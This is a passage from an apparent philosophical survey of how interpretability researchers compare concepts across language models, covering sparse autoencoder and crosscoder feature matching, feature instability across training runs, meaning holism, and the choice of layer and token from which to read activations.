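In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for "universal neurons", single units whose activity correlates across language models. Since units mix features, later studies have matched autoencoder features instead. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used features that fire together to compare the geometry of two models:

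1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly every feature fires on every token.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose firing correlates with it most.
3. Discard pairs that fire mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features have the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remain.
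4. Compare how the decoder directions of the remaining features are arranged in the two models.

The last step compares features as points, instead of the inputs used in earlier comparisons. Lan and colleagues used distance correlation and a version of CCA that drops weak patterns. For the middle layers of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, this version of CCA gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Distance correlation gave a lower score of 0.195, but random pairings scored close to 0.

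Features can fire together without having similar arrangements, so these scores aren't just a result of how the pairs were chosen. One set of pairs had an average firing correlation of about 0.6 but a CCA score of 0.03. On Churchland's view, though, the distances are what matter, and 0.195 is low. That score may be low partly because of the method. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles, so the distances between them vary little and small errors can hide real agreement.

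Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features on one topic. Between two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 on CCA, against 0.15 after shuffling, and 32 features for countries scored 0.72, against 0.14. But between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the features for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Pairing by token requires models with the same tokenizer, which rules out many comparisons between model families. Even closely related models can have features that match poorly. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, only 7% of the pairs passed the filters, and those scored 0.3. The two autoencoders had different designs, and one had twice as many features as the other, so it is hard to tell whether the poor match reflects a difference between the models or only between the autoencoders.

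### Training one dictionary on several models

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning a single one for both models. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' activation vectors for the same piece of text, a crosscoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\tfrac12(E_Ax_A+E_Bx_B)\right),\qquad \hat x_A=D_Az,\qquad \hat x_B=D_Bz.$$

Each model has its own encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, but they share the list $z$. Feature 17 therefore has one direction in model A and another in model B, and nobody has to pair them up afterwards. (As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers also train crosscoders on several layers of one model.)

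To see whether a feature belongs to both models, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

$$R=\frac{\|d_A\|}{\|d_A\|+\|d_B\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only model A has it. Both readings can be wrong. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) points out that training favours shared features because they help rebuild two models at once. Conversely, *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, warns that a sparsity penalty can shrink a shared feature in one condition and make it look specific to another. As a check, *ChronoLens* trains a second, "null" crosscoder in the same way and requires the real one to find at least twice as many specific features.

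Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 100 million matched pairs of activation vectors. To counter the crosscoder's tendency to learn shared features, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model alone. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A separately trained linear map could not transfer either feature's effect to the other model.

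The number of exclusive features in such a comparison doesn't measure how much two models differ, because the researchers decide how many to reserve. Jiralerspong and Bricken say most of the features they labelled exclusive did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They trained the crosscoder five times, with different random starts and numbers of reserved features. The Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature appeared four times, and narrower features, such as one for Taiwanese sovereignty, appeared less consistently.

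Universal sparse autoencoders (Thasarathan and colleagues, 2025), developed for vision models, also use a single dictionary. For each batch of inputs, the activity of one randomly chosen model determines which features are active, and the dictionary is trained to reconstruct every model's activity from those features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for language models, with one dictionary trained on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because the models use different tokenizers, it matches stretches of tokens that spell out the same text.

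The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries and 76.0% for a universal sparse autoencoder. When the 128 active features for a token were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four. The strength of a typical feature correlated at 0.785 between models, 1.8 times the correlation Ognev and colleagues found when they trained separate dictionaries and matched them afterwards.

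Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards features that let one model's activity rebuild another's. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and fitted new models to it. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, did 97% as well with the frozen features as with a dictionary of its own. But its encoder had learned to pick the features that the original models picked. The result therefore shows that the new model's activity contains the information needed to pick those features, but not that the model relies on them.

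*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps vectors from every model into a common space, then trains one autoencoder there without labels showing which model each vector came from. For matching text, about 24 of the 32 active features were the same in any two models, even when one of them was a model left out of the autoencoder's training.

### When two dictionaries for one model disagree

If two models were exact copies, their features should match perfectly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) in effect tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder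 direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data but with different random seeds. Two autoencoders for Pythia, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. These features weren't all noise, since one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing well.

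If researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each of two models and found that 40% of the features matched, the models might still be identical, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. The match rate between models needs to be compared with the rate between two autoencoders trained on a single model, using the same matching rule. Similarity of directions is undefined between two activation spaces, so both rates would have to be based on which features fire together.

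Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to see which features recur. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings, while the unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing random sets of unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

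The unstable features pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Different sets of directions can describe the same point, just as a point one step east and one step north on a map is also 1.41 steps to the north-east. If the points lie all over the map, there may be no reason to prefer one set of directions, and the set an autoencoder learns can depend on chance. A method that compares whole regions would find a match here that a feature-by-feature comparison misses.

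Another cause of disagreement is that a few tokens produce enormous activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variation lay along a single direction. Each autoencoder rebuilt this direction from a different handful of features. Removing these features did the most damage, so they ranked highest in importance. In the affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

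This result concerns only the top of the ranking, so it need not conflict with the finding that stable features matter more. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found that importance correlated weakly with reproducibility. When they handled the dominant direction separately, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so large activations don't explain most of the mismatch.

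Some of the differences between runs also come from the autoencoder's encoder, which estimates the active features in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best set of features for each input. On artificial data with known features, the procedure recovered nearly all of them. On real vision and language models, it made the dictionaries from different runs 17.6% more consistent than the average for six kinds of autoencoder.

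Consistency alone wouldn't prove that the features are the model's own, since a method could make the same mistake every time. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats it as a precondition, because two conflicting dictionaries can't both be true.

### Splitting, absorption and the search for a standard set

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. A small one may have a single broad feature that a larger one splits into several narrower features. A larger one may also combine features, as in an example from Grindrod (2026), *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. A small autoencoder might learn the five features *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger autoencoder can instead learn six combined features, such as *blue square* and *red circle*, so that a blue square activates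 only one.

In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. If an autoencoder has one feature for women's names and another for the name Lily, both should fire on "Lily". But the autoencoder is trained to use few features at once, so the general feature may become one for women's names other than Lily. If this happened in one model's dictionary but not in another's, a comparison would find a difference between the dictionaries even if the models themselves represented the names in the same way.

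In 2025 Leask and colleagues concluded that there is no standard set of features for autoencoders to find. They found that small dictionaries lacked features that would have helped them, and that features in large dictionaries could be broken down into those of smaller ones. If they are right, whether two models have the same features depends on the size of the dictionaries used to compare them. Grindrod considers their argument preliminary because it rests on only two autoencoders.

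Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a standard set of features may exist. They assume that a model builds each activation vector from at most $K$ of $M$ basic directions, and that the combinations it uses are varied enough. They prove that any smaller set of directions that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once. For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need extra words to describe a tree standing alone.

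The theory predicts that small dictionaries contain the most common basic features and that larger ones keep them while adding rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,000. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, as expected from splitting, but returned when it grew further. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

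This is good evidence that many features don't depend on an arbitrary choice of dictionary size. But about 30% do, even among the fairly common features that a small dictionary contains. The matches are also between dictionaries for the same model, so they don't show that two models have the same basic features.

### What a matched pair has in common

Two features that fire on the same tokens in a sample have the same extension over it, meaning they pick out the same things, but their contents may still differ. In news from 2019, a feature for Emmanuel Macron and a feature for the president of France would fire in many of the same places, but in news from 2010 they would fire in different places.

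The text samples used to match features can be small. For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens to match features between dictionaries of 32,768 features each. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens would fire only about 60 times in that sample. The researchers report that changing the amount of text didn't drastically change their overall results, but individual pairs could still be wrong.

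A shared label is even weaker evidence that two features match. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features recurred from run to run, yet automatic labels for the features could still score well. Labels can also be too short to distinguish similar features. For example, a feature labelled "bridges" might respond to any bridge in one model but only to famous bridges in another.

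Ognev and colleagues tested whether feature labels that fit one model also fit others. Only 10.6% of the labels they tested passed their threshold for clarity, about the same as for the better separate dictionaries. Labels that were clear for at least one model stayed fairly clear when applied to all four, averaging 0.85 out of 1. The features' effects on the models' output agreed less well, so Ognev and colleagues claim only partial agreement in how the models use the features.

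Beckmann and Queloz describe stricter tests for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It had to fire on many different descriptions of the bridge. It also had to fire most strongly only when the bridge was present, which rules out a general landmark feature. Finally, changing its strength had to change what Claude wrote about. If features in two models passed all these tests for the same thing, Shea would have a much better reason to assign them the same content than if they only fired together on a sample of web text.

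Failing to find a matching feature doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Llama has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but they stress that Llama may well have the concept. One model might represent a concept with a single direction while another spreads it over several.

### Whether features are the parts of word meanings

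Features could undermine meaning holism. If the meaning of "king" is built from features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, the word may get its meaning from those features instead of from its nearness to "queen" and "prince". To compare two models, we would then check whether they build the word from the same features. Grindrod calls this account of meaning the feature composition view and rejects it.

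One argument that features are parts of an activation vector's meaning is that an autoencoder rebuilds the vector by adding them up. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild many words by combining strips. But the strips would be parts of the printed words, not of their meanings. In the same way, features might be parts of a vector without being parts of its meaning.

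Grindrod then looks at what features respond to. In the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth", a small model represents "growing" mainly with four features: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that predict "me" or "myself", and one for verbs about the body. The first already contains most of the word's meaning. Randomly chosen features from Gemma-2-2B include one for references to air conditioning systems and one for a keyword in computer code, which are unlikely building blocks for other meanings. Some dictionaries have tens of millions of features, far more than the number of words whose meanings they would combine to form.

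Grindrod also takes up Fodor's old objection to definitions. If "red" means *colour* plus something else, it is hard to say what that something else is without already including colour. Features make this harder because they vary in strength, and it is unclear what it would mean for a king to be half as *royal*.

The paper analogy succeeds against the argument from rebuilding, but it suits some features better than others. Paper can be cut anywhere, and different cuts give different strips. The unstable features in GPT-2 are a little like those strips, but the stable ones turned up in nearly every run. A feature may also appear only in words about bridges, whereas a strip of paper has no such link to meaning. Grindrod accepts that the features' apparent meanings count in favour of the composition view. The example features used as evidence against that view come from only one phrase and two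 lists of 25 features, and automatic labels can mislead. If Peng and colleagues are right that very large dictionaries recover broad features, a large number of features doesn't rule out basic ones among them.

Grindrod's alternative is to treat features as extra items alongside words. They could join the network of neighbours that gives words their meaning on the differential view. But a feature is a direction, and there is always another direction between any two. That would give infinitely many features, too many to list as the nodes of a network. Grindrod replies that most of these directions mean nothing, and that there is no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*.

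This is convincing for salt and air conditioning, but less so for red and orange, where a direction halfway between them could represent reddish orange. Grindrod allows that meaning may be continuous in places. Having infinitely many features is a problem for the differential view, which requires separate neighbours, but not necessarily for every form of holism, since Churchland's concepts were regions of a continuous space.

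On that view, even a finite list of features wouldn't be enough to compare two models. A researcher can match words between the models by their spelling, but can't match features that way. If two dictionaries trained on the same model contain different features, a word's neighbours in that model will depend on which dictionary the researcher uses.

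## Where in a language model to take the reading

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activity at one place in a model, usually a single layer, and an autoencoder trained on another layer would learn different features. Scores such as CKA have the same limitation, because they compare activity from two models and researchers must choose where in each model to record it. If there is no good reason to prefer one place, the score may depend as much on that choice as on how much meaning the models share.

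### The argument from missing observation points

This worry can become an argument against comparing meanings by similarity scores. It has five premises.

1. To compare what two networks mean by "dog" from their activity, a researcher needs a reading from each network, and the two readings must correspond.
2. In the colour networks of 1998, the correspondence came free. Each network had one hidden layer and produced one vector per colour sample, so there was only one pair of vectors to compare for each sample.
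3. In a transformer, what bears on a concept lies across many layers, components and token positions, and it shifts with the surrounding text.
4. Readings from different places in the same two models can give different scores.
5. Nothing in the geometry shows which place is the right one.

If all five are true, a score describes two models at the places where the readings were taken, and it doesn't settle whether "dog" means the same thing in both.

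Others have published parts of this argument. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* lists the choice of layers among the decisions that can affect a comparison. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues support the third premise by pointing out that models that generate text one token at a time don't build an explicit representation of a sentence, because the representation is spread across layers and attention heads.

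The argument is a particular problem for Churchland, who held that a concept's content depends on its position relative to the other points in the space. Williams explains that a state space describes the activity of a single layer. A model with 32 layers has at least 32 such spaces, and "dog" may have different neighbours in each. The residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, but *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) points out that an entry may stand for different properties at different stages.

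A comparison can go wrong even between two exact copies of one model. Suppose the model arranges words by spelling in an early layer and by meaning in a late one.

| Pair | Distance in the early layer | Distance in the late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and car | 1 | 3 |
| Cat and dog | 3 | 1 |
| Car and dog | 3 | 3 |

If a researcher reads both copies at the same layer, the distances correlate at 1. They correlate at −0.5 if one copy is read at an early layer and the other at a late one, even though the copies can't differ in meaning. It is obvious which layers correspond between copies, but not between a 32-layer model and a 42-layer model from different companies.

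### How many places there are

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, recorded activity at 11 sites in the attention and MLP computations of each layer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, so 11 sites per layer would give 352 sites in each model and 352 × 352 = 123,904 ways to pair a site in one with a site in the other. Choosing among ten token positions in each model as well would raise the total to about 12.4 million.

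Most of these pairings make little sense, such as comparing an attention site in the first layer with an MLP site in the last. Researchers usually reduce the number by reading only the residual stream. Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that people often treat this stream as a model's main representation space. With one reading per layer, two 32-layer models still allow 1,024 pairs.

Choosing which token to read is harder, because a word's own token may not reflect the sense in which the word is used. Most current language models are decoders, in which the activity at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. The activity at "bank" is therefore the same in "the bank of the river" as in "the bank of England", at every layer, and only the activity at later tokens can differ between the two meanings.

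Information also spreads to words that seem unrelated to it. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) describes a test on two encoder models, in which every token can draw on the text on both sides. The researchers averaged the activity over a document's function words, such as "the" and "of", and trained a classifier to identify the document's topic from the average. Accuracy rose sharply in the later layers, around layer 19, to nearly the level reached with content words.

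Tokenizers add a further difficulty because they can split the same word differently. One model may have a single token for "nightshade" while another splits it into "night" and "shade". In a decoder, only the activity at "shade" can reflect the whole word, so averaging over both tokens mixes a reading of the whole word with a reading of its first half.

A reading of a model's activity may miss some content. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from those of the activation vectors that pass through it. If a model's weights store the fact that nightshade is poisonous, that fact may not appear in the activity until the model processes text that makes it relevant.

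### What researchers read in practice

Published studies take their readings in different places. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared nearest neighbours in 24 language models. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight models arrange 5,000 common nouns. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studied how one model, DeepSeek-V3, arranges sentences that share grammar or meaning.

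| Study | Place in the model | Tokens | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram and Schein | End of every layer | Last token only | Mostly web articles |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | End of every layer | The word's own tokens, averaged | 50 sentences, or one of three prompts |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Every layer | Last few tokens, averaged or joined end to end | The sentence by itself |
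| Lee and colleagues | 11 sites in every layer | All tokens, one row for each | Mainly mathematics problems |

Other studies report results from a single layer. For example, the main results in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) come from the second-to-last layer.

The last token can draw on the whole text, but its activity may depend heavily on how the text ends. Wolfram and Schein looked up the nearest neighbours of a web article about ice climbing at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The neighbours weren't about climbing, but many ended by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter.

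Giving every token its own row avoids this, but the rows of two tables match only if both models split the text the same way. Lee and colleagues could use one row per token because they calculated CKA between sites within one model. Averaging over tokens works for any pair of models, but it discards much of the information about word order.

### How much the choice changes the result

Schiekiera and colleagues took vectors for the same nouns from the same eight models in four contexts. In one, they averaged each noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences. In the other three, they prompted the model with a request for the noun's meaning or with the instructions for one of two word-association tasks. For each context, they correlated the similarities between nouns in each model with the average similarities in the other seven. The correlation was 0.57 with ordinary sentences and 0.79 to 0.80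 with the prompts.

The context also changed which layer best matched the model's word choices. In one task, the model received a noun and 16 other words, and had to choose the two most closely related to the noun. Schiekiera and colleagues used millions of these choices to work out which nouns each model treated as similar, then looked for the layer whose geometry best fitted those similarities. On average, this layer was about 30% of the way through the network with the three prompts and about 72% with ordinary sentences. In a 32-layer model, those are about layers 10 and 23.

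The higher agreement doesn't make the prompts the better choice. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes a word's senses and topics, which would blur the reading. But someone who thinks that meaning lies in how people use words has a reason to prefer ordinary sentences, since nouns rarely appear in requests for definitions.

The results for DeepSeek-V3 show that layers also differ in what they are sensitive to. Acevedo and colleagues paired each sentence with one that had the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They then measured whether sentences that were neighbours in one set had partners that were neighbours in the other, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the nearest neighbours always match). They did the same with sentences and their paraphrases.

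With the token vectors joined end to end, the grammatical partners scored above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the vectors lowered these scores, but they stayed above 0.4. The paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and averaging raised their scores, presumably because paraphrases put the same ideas in a different order. Averaging token vectors in a central layer therefore captures much more of the meaning than joining them in order in an early layer, which mostly measures grammar.

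These comparisons were within one model, but the choice of layer can also change the conclusions of a comparison between models. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, alignment at the first layer is lower for paraphrases than for sentences with scrambled words, but it becomes higher for paraphrases within the early layers. Reading only the first layer would therefore have reversed the ranking.

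Image networks have a similar problem with positions. An image network typically produces a vector for each location in a picture, and the usual way to compare two pictures is to compare the vectors at matching locations. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks*, object that this confuses what is in a picture with where it is. If $v_{1,s}$ and $v_{2,s}$ are the vectors at location $s$ in two pictures, the usual similarity is the first sum below, and theirs is the second:

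$$\sum_s v_{1,s}\cdot v_{2,s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\pi}\sum_s v_{1,s}\cdot v_{2,\pi(s)}.$$

The second formula takes the highest similarity over every way $\pi$ of pairing the locations. Suppose one picture has a cat on the left and grass on the right, and the other has them swapped. If the vectors for cat and grass have length 1 and are at right angles, the usual similarity is 0 and the second formula gives 2.

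To test this, Wald and colleagues cut two overlapping squares from each photograph in a set. The squares shared more than two-thirds of their pixels, but the usual method detected hardly any similarity between them in most layers. When the locations could be matched freely, the similarity was visible in every layer. The new method was also better at finding photographs of the same objects, for all five image models tested.

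Matching token vectors regardless of position could help compare sentences whose words come in a different order, but it can't simply replace the usual position-by-position comparison. Before attention has mixed the tokens, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same word vectors, so position-free matching would treat them as identical. That is fine for checking whether both sentences mention a dog, but it misses the difference in who bit whom.

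The fourth premise is therefore true. The fifth is more doubtful, and there are several ways to resist it.

### Matching layers by depth

One reply is that comparing the models directly shows which layers correspond. Wolfram and Schein compared every layer of one model with every layer of another on 2,048 web texts, measuring how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours the two layers shared. For an article on ice climbing, Llama-3.1-8B's layer 10 and Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 shared seven of the ten neighbours. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six, while Llama's own layers 10 and 30 shared none.

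The same pattern held generally. In a table with one model's layers down the side and the other's along the top, the high scores lie roughly along the diagonal. For every pair among the 24 models, layers near the diagonal were more alike on average than the rest, even after correcting for the resemblance between adjacent layers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports a similar diagonal using CKA, with scores above 0.7 at nearly all depths for most pairs of models.

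Wolfram and Schein conclude that the neighbours at a given depth aren't arbitrary, since separately trained models agree on them, and aren't obvious, since they change from layer to layer. This is good evidence that the correspondence between layers is real, and it gives a researcher an objective reason to compare, for example, layer 10 with layer 20.

The correspondence is loose, however. Layer 10 of Llama is 31% of the way through its 32 layers, while layer 20 of Gemma is 48% of the way through its 42. The diagonal test is also easy to pass when the models have very different depths. If one model has 80 layers and the other has 32, each layer of the smaller model counts as near the diagonal when paired with any of 49 layers of the larger one. Wolfram and Schein also found that the early layers in such pairs match almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond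 to a few in the smaller.

The inputs also affect how well layers match. When one model processed books in English and the other processed the German translations, the diagonal was weak. When a base model and its instruction-tuned version processed prompts that test instruction following, their later layers agreed much less than on web text. Layers at similar depths in two models may also have somewhat different functions. Acevedo and colleagues found that the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier in Gemma3-12b than in DeepSeek-V3, and then dipped.

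A more serious gap is that knowing which layers correspond doesn't show which depth to read. The neighbours at layer 10 may depend on a sign-off about Twitter, and both models agree on them anyway. Agreement at that depth therefore doesn't show whether the models share a concept of ice climbing.

One way to choose a depth is to find where some property is easiest to read, as in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026). In five models, a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones worked best about 65–70% of the way through. This agreement is encouraging, but the shallowest depth tested was 60%, so it covers only the last part of the network. At that depth in Llama-3.2-1B, the direction calculated in the standard way pointed toward incorrect answers. Subtracting the activity for wrong answers fixed this, so the result depended on the method as well as the layer.

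### Reporting every layer

A researcher could also report the whole table of scores instead of choosing a layer. This is more informative than a single number, because two models that agree in their early layers and differ in their late ones could have the same average score as two models that agree moderately throughout.

Picking the highest entry in the table inflates the score, as Gröger and colleagues pointed out. The inflation is worse with 123,904 pairs of sites than with 1,024 pairs of layers. Their calibration against shuffled inputs corrects for this if it covers every pair the researcher searched. The researcher can also choose the pair on one set of inputs and calculate the score on a different set.

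Reducing the table to one number isn't straightforward, even if we don't search for the highest entry. Suppose models A and B each have two layers, with these similarities.

| | B's first layer | B's second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A's first layer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A's second layer | 0.8 | 0.75 |

If we match each layer of A to its most similar layer in B, both layers of A match B's first layer, and the average similarity is 0.85. If we match each layer of B to its most similar layer in A, the average is 0.825. The result therefore depends on which model we start from, and the first calculation leaves out B's second layer.

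Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers of two networks at once. They allow a layer to match several layers of the other network in part, and they choose the arrangement that minimizes the total mismatch. The method gives one score for the whole comparison and works for networks of different depths. In their tests, early layers matched early layers and deeper ones kept their relative positions.

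A defender of Churchland could join the vectors from every layer into one long vector for each word, giving each word one position in a single space, as in the colour networks. But the layers with the strongest activity would dominate the distances between words, much as one strong distinction dominated CKA in the mushroom example. Researchers would then have to choose how much weight to give each layer instead of which layer to use.

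Neither approach settles which token to read or where within a layer to read it. Wolfram and Schein's table covers every layer, but only at the last token and the end of each layer.

### Choosing places by what they do

One could instead choose where to take the reading based on what the model does with the activity there. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop an account of this kind, in which a network carries out a computation if its internal causes and effects match those of the computation at a more abstract level.

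Suppose we think a model determines whether a plant is poisonous before advising whether to eat it. To test whether the activity at some site carries that intermediate result, we can record the activity while the model processes a question about nightshade, then insert it while the model processes a question about redcurrants. If the site carries the result, the model should now advise against eating the redcurrants but still describe them as red. If the advice doesn't change, the site is probably the wrong place to look for the model's concept of poison, even if its geometry neatly separates poisonous plants from edible ones.

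Lee and colleagues show how a causal test can decide between layers that a geometric method suggests. In six sets of models, they used 87 mathematics problems to find the layers whose pattern of similarity to the rest of the model changed most when training improved the model's reasoning. They then copied the weights of those layers into another model of the same design. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of problems. Copying the same number of other layers lowered it on average.

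With harder competition problems from 2025, the geometric method selected layers that didn't overlap the original ones in any of the six sets. These layers were also less useful, since even on the 2025 problems, copying them beat copying randomly chosen layers in only one of the six sets. The method's choice of layers therefore depended on the problems used, and the causal test gave a reason to prefer the original choice. But the test measured mathematical performance, and improving that falls well short of locating a concept.

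Choosing places by their effects is the best answer to the fifth premise, but it has two drawbacks. It may pick out several places, especially if, as Mallory argues, transformers have several kinds of vehicle, and a comparison would then need a score for each. It also relies on more than geometry. That fits Shea's later view, on which a resemblance gives a network content only if the network uses it. It is more awkward for Churchland, because a researcher must know what the states do before measuring how they are arranged.

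### Using continuations instead of activity

Liu and colleagues avoid internal sites altogether. They represent a text by how likely the model is to continue it in each possible way. If $t$ is a continuation with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, its score after a text $s$ is

$$M(t\mid s)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(a_i\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\Big)^{1/m},$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for the next token. Two texts mean the same thing to the model if every continuation has the same score after both.

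Nobody can check every continuation, so they sample some. To compare texts $u$ and $v$, the model writes $n$ continuations of each. The distance between the texts is the average difference in log score over all $2n$ of them:

$$d(u,v)\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_t\big|\log M(t\mid u)-\log M(t\mid v)\big|.$$

Ten to twenty continuations per text are enough for a good approximation. A sentence about a man slicing a bottle with a sword comes out close to its paraphrase because the same continuations are plausible after both. The distances agree well with people's judgements of similarity. The method can also represent one-way relations, such as when one sentence implies another but not the reverse, which an ordinary distance can't.

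A researcher could compare two models by calculating these distances in each and correlating the two lists, as Laakso and Cottrell did with activation vectors. This would not require choosing a layer, component or token position.

The researcher still has to decide how many continuations to sample, how long they should be and which distance formula to use. Tokenizers also matter again, because the exponent $1/m$ depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a continuation is 16 times as probable after $u$ as after $v$. It adds 1.39 to the sum in a model that splits it into two tokens, but only 0.69 in a model that splits it into four. The researcher also has to choose a context again, because Liu and colleagues need text on both sides of a single word to represent it. They take this text from Wikipedia articles.

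Behaviour doesn't provide a neutral standard either. Schiekiera and colleagues asked models to choose related words from a list and, in a second task, to name five words that came to mind. Word similarities based on the first task correlated at 0.43 with those in the models' activity, while those based on the second correlated at only 0.18. One likely reason is that free answers rarely overlap, which makes the similarities based on them noisier.

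If continuations determine meaning, the comparison can also show less. Two models that continue every text alike would share meanings whatever happens inside them, so similar activity would be at best indirect evidence of shared meaning. That view of meaning may be right, but accepting it means giving up Churchland's claim.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

A result can depend on a choice without being arbitrary, as long as there is a good reason for the choice. For example, someone comparing the climates of London and Sydney has to decide when to take the temperatures. Comparing July with July is misleading, because it is summer in London and winter in Sydney. Knowing what causes the seasons gives us a good reason to compare July in one city with January in the other.

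Grujičić argues that comparisons between image networks and the brain do face a problem of this kind, because different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as the shared one and there are no grounds for choosing between the measures. That argument concerns the choice of formula, but there are at least some grounds for choosing where in a language model to take the reading.

The fifth premise claims that geometry can't show which places in two models correspond, and that it can't show which of the corresponding places carries a given content. The first claim is largely false for layers, since the diagonal appears in every pair of models that Wolfram and Schein tested. The second still looks true. Causal tests can help decide which place carries the content, but they rely on what the model does, not on geometry alone.

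The argument refutes the claim that one similarity score, from one layer and one kind of context, shows that two models share a concept. It is also a problem for any view that defines a word's content in a model by its position in a single activation space, or by its nearest neighbours, because those neighbours can differ at every layer. A defender of the differential view would have to say which layer's neighbours count, or accept that a word has several meanings at once within one model.

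A comparison is easier to defend if researchers state where they read each model's activity and why. For the concept of poison, a researcher could use interventions to find where each model's activity affects its advice about eating things, then compare the geometry of the activity there, using plants left out of the search. If the result also held at adjacent layers and in several kinds of sentence, it would be hard to dismiss as a product of where the researcher chose to look. If it held for definitions but not for ordinary sentences, the two models might define "poisonous" similarly when asked but use the word differently.

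## Whether matching activations bring matching behaviour

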